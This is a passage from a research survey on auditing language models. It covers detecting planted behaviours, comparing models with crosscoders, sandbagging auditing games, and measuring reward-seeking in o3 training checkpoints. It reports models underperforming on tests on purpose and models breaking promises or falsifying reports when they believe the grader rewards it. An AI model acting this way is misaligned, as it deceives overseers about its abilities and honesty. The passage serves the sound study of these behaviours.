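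More natural models were sometimes easier to read. Among the race-bias models, the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the Logit Lens, revealed more relevant words in those with better medical accuracy, but among the gender-bias models it revealed fewer in those with better chat quality. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 models from the Model Organism Lottery, the Logit Lens worked better on those with more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). These are only correlations, and the models also differed in how they were trained. But damage to a model may sometimes hide a behaviour, so an undamaged model is not necessarily the hardest to audit.

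Most of the strongest results do not hold under these more realistic kinds of training. Text completion loses most of its advantage when a model learns from demonstrations, and oracles find only about a tenth of the behaviours built into ordinary post-training. The benefit of having a reference model seems more robust, though so far only in small models. Simple questioning also remains useful when a behaviour appears in ordinary replies. Using chat alone, the agent in AuditBench reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond.

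### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not penalise an agent that always reports something suspicious. Real auditors also need to know how often they would wrongly flag a harmless model. Egler and colleagues measured this for agents that judge whether fine-tuning jobs are harmful. The agents could see the training data and query both the original and fine-tuned models. With all of their tools, they detected 56.2% of harmful jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

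At these rates, if one job in 100 were harmful, about 36% of the alarms would be correct. The 1% false-alarm rate is also imprecise, because it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits of five harmless models.

Detection rates for agents with fewer tools help separate the value of the training data from the value of comparing the models. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, agents that could only question the two models detected 1.4% of harmful jobs, while agents that could only read the training data detected 23.1%. Agents with both detected 20.3%, no better than with the data alone. Comparing the models' text outputs was almost useless when the agent didn't know what to ask. These agents had no access to activations or logits, so the result is not evidence about methods that use them.

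Auditing gave better results in an easier test, where the models had not been trained in concealment. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

### Auditing without the base model

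An auditor who can't get the base model can compare the target with models from other developers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes giving the same prompts to the target and to a varied panel of these models. The method does not assume the panel is correct or unbiased. If only the target avoids a subject, the cause could plausibly be its developer's training, but it could also be its pretraining data. The comparison would also miss any behaviour the target shares with the whole panel.

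Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, apply the same idea to activations. They train one sparse dictionary on several models at once, much like a crosscoder with more than two models. For each piece of text *x*, this "atlas" gives a list of feature strengths *z*(*x*) based on the panel's activations. To add a target model, they keep the atlas fixed and fit only a matrix *D* that predicts the target's activations from those strengths. The part it fails to predict is

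*r*(*x*) = *h*_target(*x*) − *D* *z*(*x*)

They then train a second dictionary on these residuals. If the target's activation is (5, 2) and the atlas predicts (5, 0), the second dictionary has to reconstruct the residual, (0, 2). Its features should represent what the target has and the panel lacks.

Wu and Che used LoRA adapters to plant three odd aims, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in Mistral and Qwen models with 7 billion parameters. For each target, they used an atlas built from four other models. The planted mechanism was the top-ranked residual feature in all six test runs, and intervening on the residual features stopped the planted behaviour completely in both targets. An ordinary autoencoder and a two-model crosscoder failed to rank the mechanism first on Mistral.

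However, the residual contains much more than what is unique to the target. The atlas did not explain 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations and 73% in Qwen's. Even for models in the panel, it left 31% to 53% unexplained. A feature that every panel model has can therefore still appear in the residual because the atlas is too small or inaccurate. Running the second dictionary on panel models would show how often this happens.

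This matters for Wu and Che's findings on the ordinary Qwen model. Its residual included features for justifying emergency powers, media shutdowns during unrest and limits on individual rights. Steering with these features changed how often Qwen refused political prompts and how often it framed them in terms of law and order, but produced no change on 100 unrelated prompts. This is good evidence that the features affect Qwen's behaviour. But Wu and Che describe the finding as relative to their panel and prompts, and it doesn't show which training data or reward produced the features.

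The auditor can also create a comparison by training the target further. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. The auditors could compare them with a weaker model known to be harmless, but this helped little because the sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model. In the first phase, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly and flagged all three harmless models as sandbagging.

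In the second phase, the auditors could fine-tune the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct example from a test was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance, so a large jump in the score suggested hidden ability. This exposed a sandbagging model that the auditors had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, because harmless models sometimes improved as well. To interpret such a jump, an auditor needs to know how much an honest model of similar ability would gain from the same example. The weaker reference model that Taylor and colleagues provided could give only a rough estimate of this gain.

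## Comparisons of released models and production training runs

Nobody planted the political features that Wu and Che found in the ordinary Qwen model, so explanations of them can't be checked against a known answer. The same is true of most differences between released models. An auditor can often establish that a difference exists and affects behaviour, but usually has to guess which part of training caused it.

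### Models with different architectures

New models often have new architectures, so an auditor can't subtract the old model's weights from the new model's. The auditor can still compare the two models with a crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use one in this way. They also changed the design to counter the ordinary crosscoder's bias towards shared latents.

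Their version, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), divides the dictionary into three parts before training. Set *A* can reconstruct only the first model's activations, set *B* only the second's, and set *S* both:

*ĥ*₁ = Σ *f*ᵢ*a*ᵢ over the latents in *A* and *S*

*ĥ*₂ = Σ *f*ᵢ*b*ᵢ over the latents in *B* and *S*

The loss is mainly the sum of the two models' reconstruction errors. A latent in *A* has no vector for the second model, so that model's error can't push the latent towards a shared meaning. The drawback is that researchers have to choose the size of each part in advance, and training will fill *A* and *B* even if the models hardly differ.

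On artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the DFC found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did. The DFC also generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that it labelled exclusive, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because an auditor can test and discard them, but can't investigate a difference that the method missed.

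They then compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The table shows what happened when they steered with the clearest latents.

| Latent | Model | Strengthened | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen3 8B | Writes propaganda about Tiananmen Square, a subject it normally refuses to discuss | Gives a more truthful answer |
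| American exceptionalism | Llama 3.1 8B | Turns a balanced reply into a claim of American superiority | No interpretable effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Attempts text it would normally refuse, but mostly invents it |
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Writes propaganda | Stops censoring |

Qwen also had narrower latents for official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Steering the two main political latents on 30 prompts had a strong effect in the expected model and almost none in the other. Prompts about other countries still produced text about the Chinese Communist Party or America, so the latents don't seem to represent propaganda or national pride in general.

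Jiralerspong and Bricken ran another check that didn't rely on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each latent's direction, and steered both models. A language model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and they subtracted this rating from 6 to get an exclusivity score. All the latents in the table scored 5, the maximum. A real difference between the models should produce a high score, but so would a bad translation.

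Most of the supposedly exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers found those in the table by picking labels that sounded concerning and testing them. They expected the political latents because of earlier work by Rager and colleagues, but the copyright latent surprised them, so it is better evidence that the method can find unknown differences. When they trained the Llama–Qwen DFC three times with different random seeds, the broad Communist Party latent appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism latent appeared twice.

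### Deliberate tuning, filtered data or pretraining text

Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where these latents came from. One possible cause of the Communist Party latent in Qwen is that Alibaba filtered the training data. Steering the model to suppress the latent produced a more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square, so the model had learned at least some of the facts. Filtering therefore can't have removed the subject, though it might have changed the balance of the text.

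The effects of deliberate tuning are harder to separate from those of the pretraining text. A model trained on a lot of Chinese state media could learn a direction for the official view simply because doing so helps it predict the next word. Chat training might then have taught it to refuse such questions or to give the official answer.

The DeepSeek result adds less evidence than it seems to, because the two Chinese models are related. DeepSeek made its 8-billion-parameter model by training the Qwen3 8B base model on text written by R1. The latent could have come from the shared base model, or each model could have acquired it in later training. Steering the base model in the same direction would help an auditor decide between these explanations.

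The copyright latent more likely came from later training, since ordinary web pages seldom contain an assistant refusing to reproduce a text. But the latent would probably look much the same whether OpenAI used a reward that penalised copying or trained the model to imitate replies that contained refusals.

Pretraining seems the most likely source of the American exceptionalism latent, because English text contains many such claims. Llama's normal reply was balanced, so the latent is evidence that the model can express this view, not that it tends to promote it. Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that "exclusive" describes the representation. Llama may have learned the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having a direction that matches Qwen's.

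### What reasoning training adds

Comparing a reasoning model with its base model removes differences in pretraining. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the reasoning model from the base model using a few interpretable parts.

They first averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its written reasoning. A sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 latents then sorted these sentences into kinds of step, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they trained a vector to add to the base model's activations so that the base model would choose the reasoning model's next token where the two would otherwise disagree.

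The resulting hybrid uses both models. The base model writes the answer, and whenever the models disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determine which kind of step is due. The hybrid then adds the matching vector to the base model. Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the improvement this recovered:

(hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model accuracy − base accuracy)

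If the base model solved 40% of problems, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid would recover 75% of the gap. The table gives averages over three sets of mathematics problems.

| How the reasoning model was trained | Models | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 4 Open-Reasoner-Zero models | About 76% |
| Imitating R1's reasoning | 4 DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | About 11% |
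| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | QwQ-32B | About 20% |

The hybrids built from the reinforcement learning models steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Among the distilled models, the two smallest recovered almost nothing and the two largest recovered 15% to 20%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly taught models when to use steps the base model could already perform, while imitation taught the distilled models new ways to reason.

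The hybrid uses the trained reasoning model throughout, and deciding when to check a result may be most of the skill, so the 76% doesn't show that the base model could have done nearly as well by itself.

The comparison also mixes the objective with the source of the text. The reinforcement learning models were trained on their own outputs, while the distilled ones were trained on another model's. When Mukherjee and colleagues counted unchanged weights, they found that a similar difference in data could matter more than the loss. A useful next step would be to run the test on a model fine-tuned to imitate its own correct answers. If the hybrid recovered most of that gap too, a low recovery rate would suggest learning from another model's reasoning, rather than supervised training in general. That could still help an auditor work out where a reasoning model came from.

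### Reward-seeking in checkpoints of o3

Checkpoints from one run differ only in how much of the training they have had. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used four checkpoints from an OpenAI run to study how training changed what a model was aiming for. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The run trained the reasoning model o3 with a focus on capabilities and no safety training, so the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released.

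Højmark and colleagues change a model's beliefs about the grader to distinguish a model that aims to do what its developers intend from one that aims for a high grade. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs, whether it pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

To change the model's beliefs, the researchers fine-tune it on made-up memos, articles and training manuals. One copy of the model gets documents describing a grader that prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. A second copy gets documents with these preferences swapped. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. The documents never show an AI system acting on the preferences, so that the model can't simply imitate one.

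The two opposing preferences are necessary because models tend to assume that different authorities agree. In an early test with only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required list comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, so it started using list comprehensions.

If *R* is the share of solutions that use comprehensions, the measure is

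Δ = logit *R*(grader prefers them, users don't) − logit *R*(users prefer them, grader doesn't)

Here logit *R* means log[*R* / (1 − *R*)], not the logits a model computes for tokens. A positive Δ means that the model's behavior matches the grader's preference. Log-odds allow fairer comparisons between habits that start out common and those that start out rare.

The researchers first tested this on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The measure identified the right authority in nearly every case, except that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training and to the original model's lean towards the grader. That seems plausible, and it would make a change in Δ between checkpoints more trustworthy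 than the value of Δ for a single model.

Each o3 checkpoint had 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of three coding habits, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average lean towards the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps between those other three authorities changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but mixed on two of the other main sets.

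The increase might occur because later checkpoints learn more from the documents. The gaps between the other authorities stayed stable, which is some evidence against this explanation. It is not decisive, because learning more from the documents could strengthen an existing preference for the grader and have no effect where the model was indifferent. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the increase.

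They also tested honesty. Some documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others said the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column is calculated from the rounded percentages.

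| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The pattern was similar when the model had to decide whether to falsify a report. This is rather strong evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it thought would earn reward. But the promise task closely resembles the situations in the documents, so the size of the effect may be different in less familiar situations.

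Models known to exploit their rewards also scored higher. On the short Python problems, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preferred list style from 33 to 86 percentage points. Kimi K2.5's shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), the first attempt to replicate the o3 finding on an open model, compared Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is small by current standards and presumably had much less of this training than o3, so the result doesn't refute the o3 finding. But it does make it less likely that all such training produces reward-seeking.

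### How reinforcement learning spreads a trait

Højmark and colleagues measured a trend but did not show which part of training caused it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

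A related approach borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which describes how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, training changes each reply's probability in proportion to how far its reward is above or below average. The trait then changes at a rate proportional to its covariance with the reward. For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, this is

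rate of change ∝ *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀)

where *p* is the share of replies with the trait, *r*₁ is their average reward and *r*₀ is the average reward of the rest.

Suppose 20% of replies contain an apology, and these receive an average reward of 0.7 while the others receive 0.5. The product is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032, so apologies become more common. This holds even if the reward function ignores apologies and the apologetic replies happen to be more accurate. If only 1% of replies contained an apology, the product would be about 0.002, and if none did, apologies could not become more common.

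*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* illustrates this with a tiny model trained by GRPO. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but the researchers made an unrewarded trait correlate with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes.

An auditor could use the equation backwards to estimate a habit's reward advantage from how much its frequency changed. Suppose one habit rises from 2% to 4% of replies and another from 50% to 52%. Both gain two percentage points, but the first gain implies about nine times the reward advantage. The auditor still couldn't tell whether the habit itself was rewarded or merely accompanied something else that was. The auditor would learn nothing about a habit that stayed at zero, because it never appeared in a reply that could be rewarded.

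Developers know the reward and have the starting checkpoint, so they can also predict the effects of training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes these predictions from how common a behaviour is after supervised fine-tuning and its advantage under the reward. It predicts that the reward itself increases at a rate of κησ, where σ is the spread of rewards among replies to the same prompt and κη is a constant for the training recipe. The developers fitted κη on a single run, then predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

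In real networks, making one reply more likely also changes the probability of others, so a trait can spread to situations where training never rewarded it.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest why reward-seeking in particular might spread. A trick that works in one training environment is reinforced only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in every environment. More varied training should therefore favour reward-seeking, even if it starts out very rare. This is only a guess, but if o3's training was more varied than Olmo 3's, that might help explain why the two models gave different results.

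### Comparisons that developers make before release

Developers can compare checkpoints that outsiders never see. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, has a section on how internal representations changed during training, with one part comparing the model's internals and another using logit amplification. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing to track how the model came to behave differently when it recognised a test. The card also describes suppressing the internal representations of this awareness and measuring how the model's behaviour changed in scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour.

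Anthropic has also looked for awareness of the grader in later models. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor reading the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of it in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, simple classifiers could use the activations to distinguish training environments that were easy to exploit from those that were not, and this distinction grew over training. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

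The drop in reward suggests that the model was earning some of its reward by attending to the grader. This evidence would be more convincing with a random direction as a control.

A developer with the training data can also look for the examples responsible for a behaviour. Ai2, the institute that makes Olmo, describes one case in *How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior* (2026). Goodfire used Ai2's published data and models to predict how preference training would change behaviour. It traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, then tested targeted fixes. As an outsider, Goodfire could do this only because Ai2 had released the whole training process.

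### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

An auditor with a single released model can train it further and compare the two versions, as Taylor and colleagues did with sandbagging models. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, do this to look for behaviour that appears only in unusual contexts. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let training change only a random fraction of the weights, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the behaviour should need only a small change to show it in every context.

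They compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning:

recovered elicitability = score after limited fine-tuning / score after full fine-tuning

If limited training raises a model's score for some behaviour to 60 and full training raises it to 80, the result is 60/80, or 0.75. The fraction of weights to train has to be chosen carefully, because the model learns nothing if too few are trained, and if too many are, it learns the behaviour even if it didn't have it before.

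The method distinguished models with planted behaviours from their controls, including seven AuditBench models that the researchers had selected for showing their behaviour clearly. The researchers also tested ordinary released models. A large automated search in earlier work had found prompts that made one of these, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's weights trainable, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two.

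This agrees with the search, but the other two behaviours may also have been harder to teach. Developers train models not to insult people or recommend drugs, and probably do much less to stop them from claiming to have run code. Dividing by the score after full fine-tuning corrects for the final level a model can reach, but not for how much it resists the training before reaching that level.

Another test avoids this problem by teaching the same behaviour to different models. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, while Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B do not. Gemma recovered the full effect with 15% to 25% of the adapter's weights, and the other two did not. However, the models have different architectures and may learn at different speeds for unrelated reasons. The exact fraction is also only a rough estimate, since the paper puts Gemma's threshold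 for distress at only 5% in a separate comparison with harmless habits, such as answering in Greek.

The auditor also has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, and Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. It is therefore probably best used to follow up a suspicion from another source, such as a latent found by a crosscoder.

### Undisclosed changes and undisclosed parentage

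The comparisons so far assume that the auditor knows which models are involved. A company that sells access to a model can change it without telling anyone, and a developer can release a model without saying what it was built from.

An auditor can check whether a model has changed by sending it the same prompt many times on two dates and comparing the replies. Suppose a model asked to name a colour says "blue" in 60 of 100 replies in March and 42 of 100 in April. The auditor can pool the 200 replies, shuffle them into two groups of 100 many times, and count how often the groups differ by at least 18 "blue" replies. This happens in fewer than 2% of shuffles, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But if the auditor had tried 20 prompts, the probability of at least one result this extreme would be roughly one in four even if the model had not changed. An auditor who tests many prompts therefore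 needs a stricter threshold or a single statistic that combines them all.

A significant result shows that the replies changed, but not that the company retrained the model. The company might have edited the hidden instructions, changed the sampling temperature or stored the weights at lower precision. Such changes can affect replies as much as training does. For example, lower precision alone brought some censorship back in R1 1776. If the weights are public, the auditor can run the model under several settings and see which one reproduces the new replies.

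Parentage is easier to establish when the models' weights are available. Because neuron order is arbitrary, two models trained from different random starting points should not match neuron by neuron. If two models' weights match much better in their existing order than in thousands of random orders, the models almost certainly share an ancestor or a random starting point. The match doesn't show which model came first.

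A developer who wanted to hide the connection could reorder the neurons. An auditor could then match neurons twice, once by their incoming weights and once by their outgoing weights. The two matchings should agree if the models are related, whereas in unrelated models they should agree on only about one neuron by chance. Other disguises, such as rotating the activations throughout the network, would require different tests.

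These tests don't work when only the outputs are available or the architectures differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that other researchers have used measures of overall distance between models to detect stolen ones. Similar behaviour is weaker evidence than matching weights, because two developers may have trained on much the same web pages.

A model can also derive from another through its training data. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B got its weights from Qwen and much of its reasoning from R1, but comparing weights would reveal only the link to Qwen. The low recovery rates that Venhoff and colleagues found for distilled models might suggest that a model had learned from another model's reasoning, but they would not show which model it learned from.
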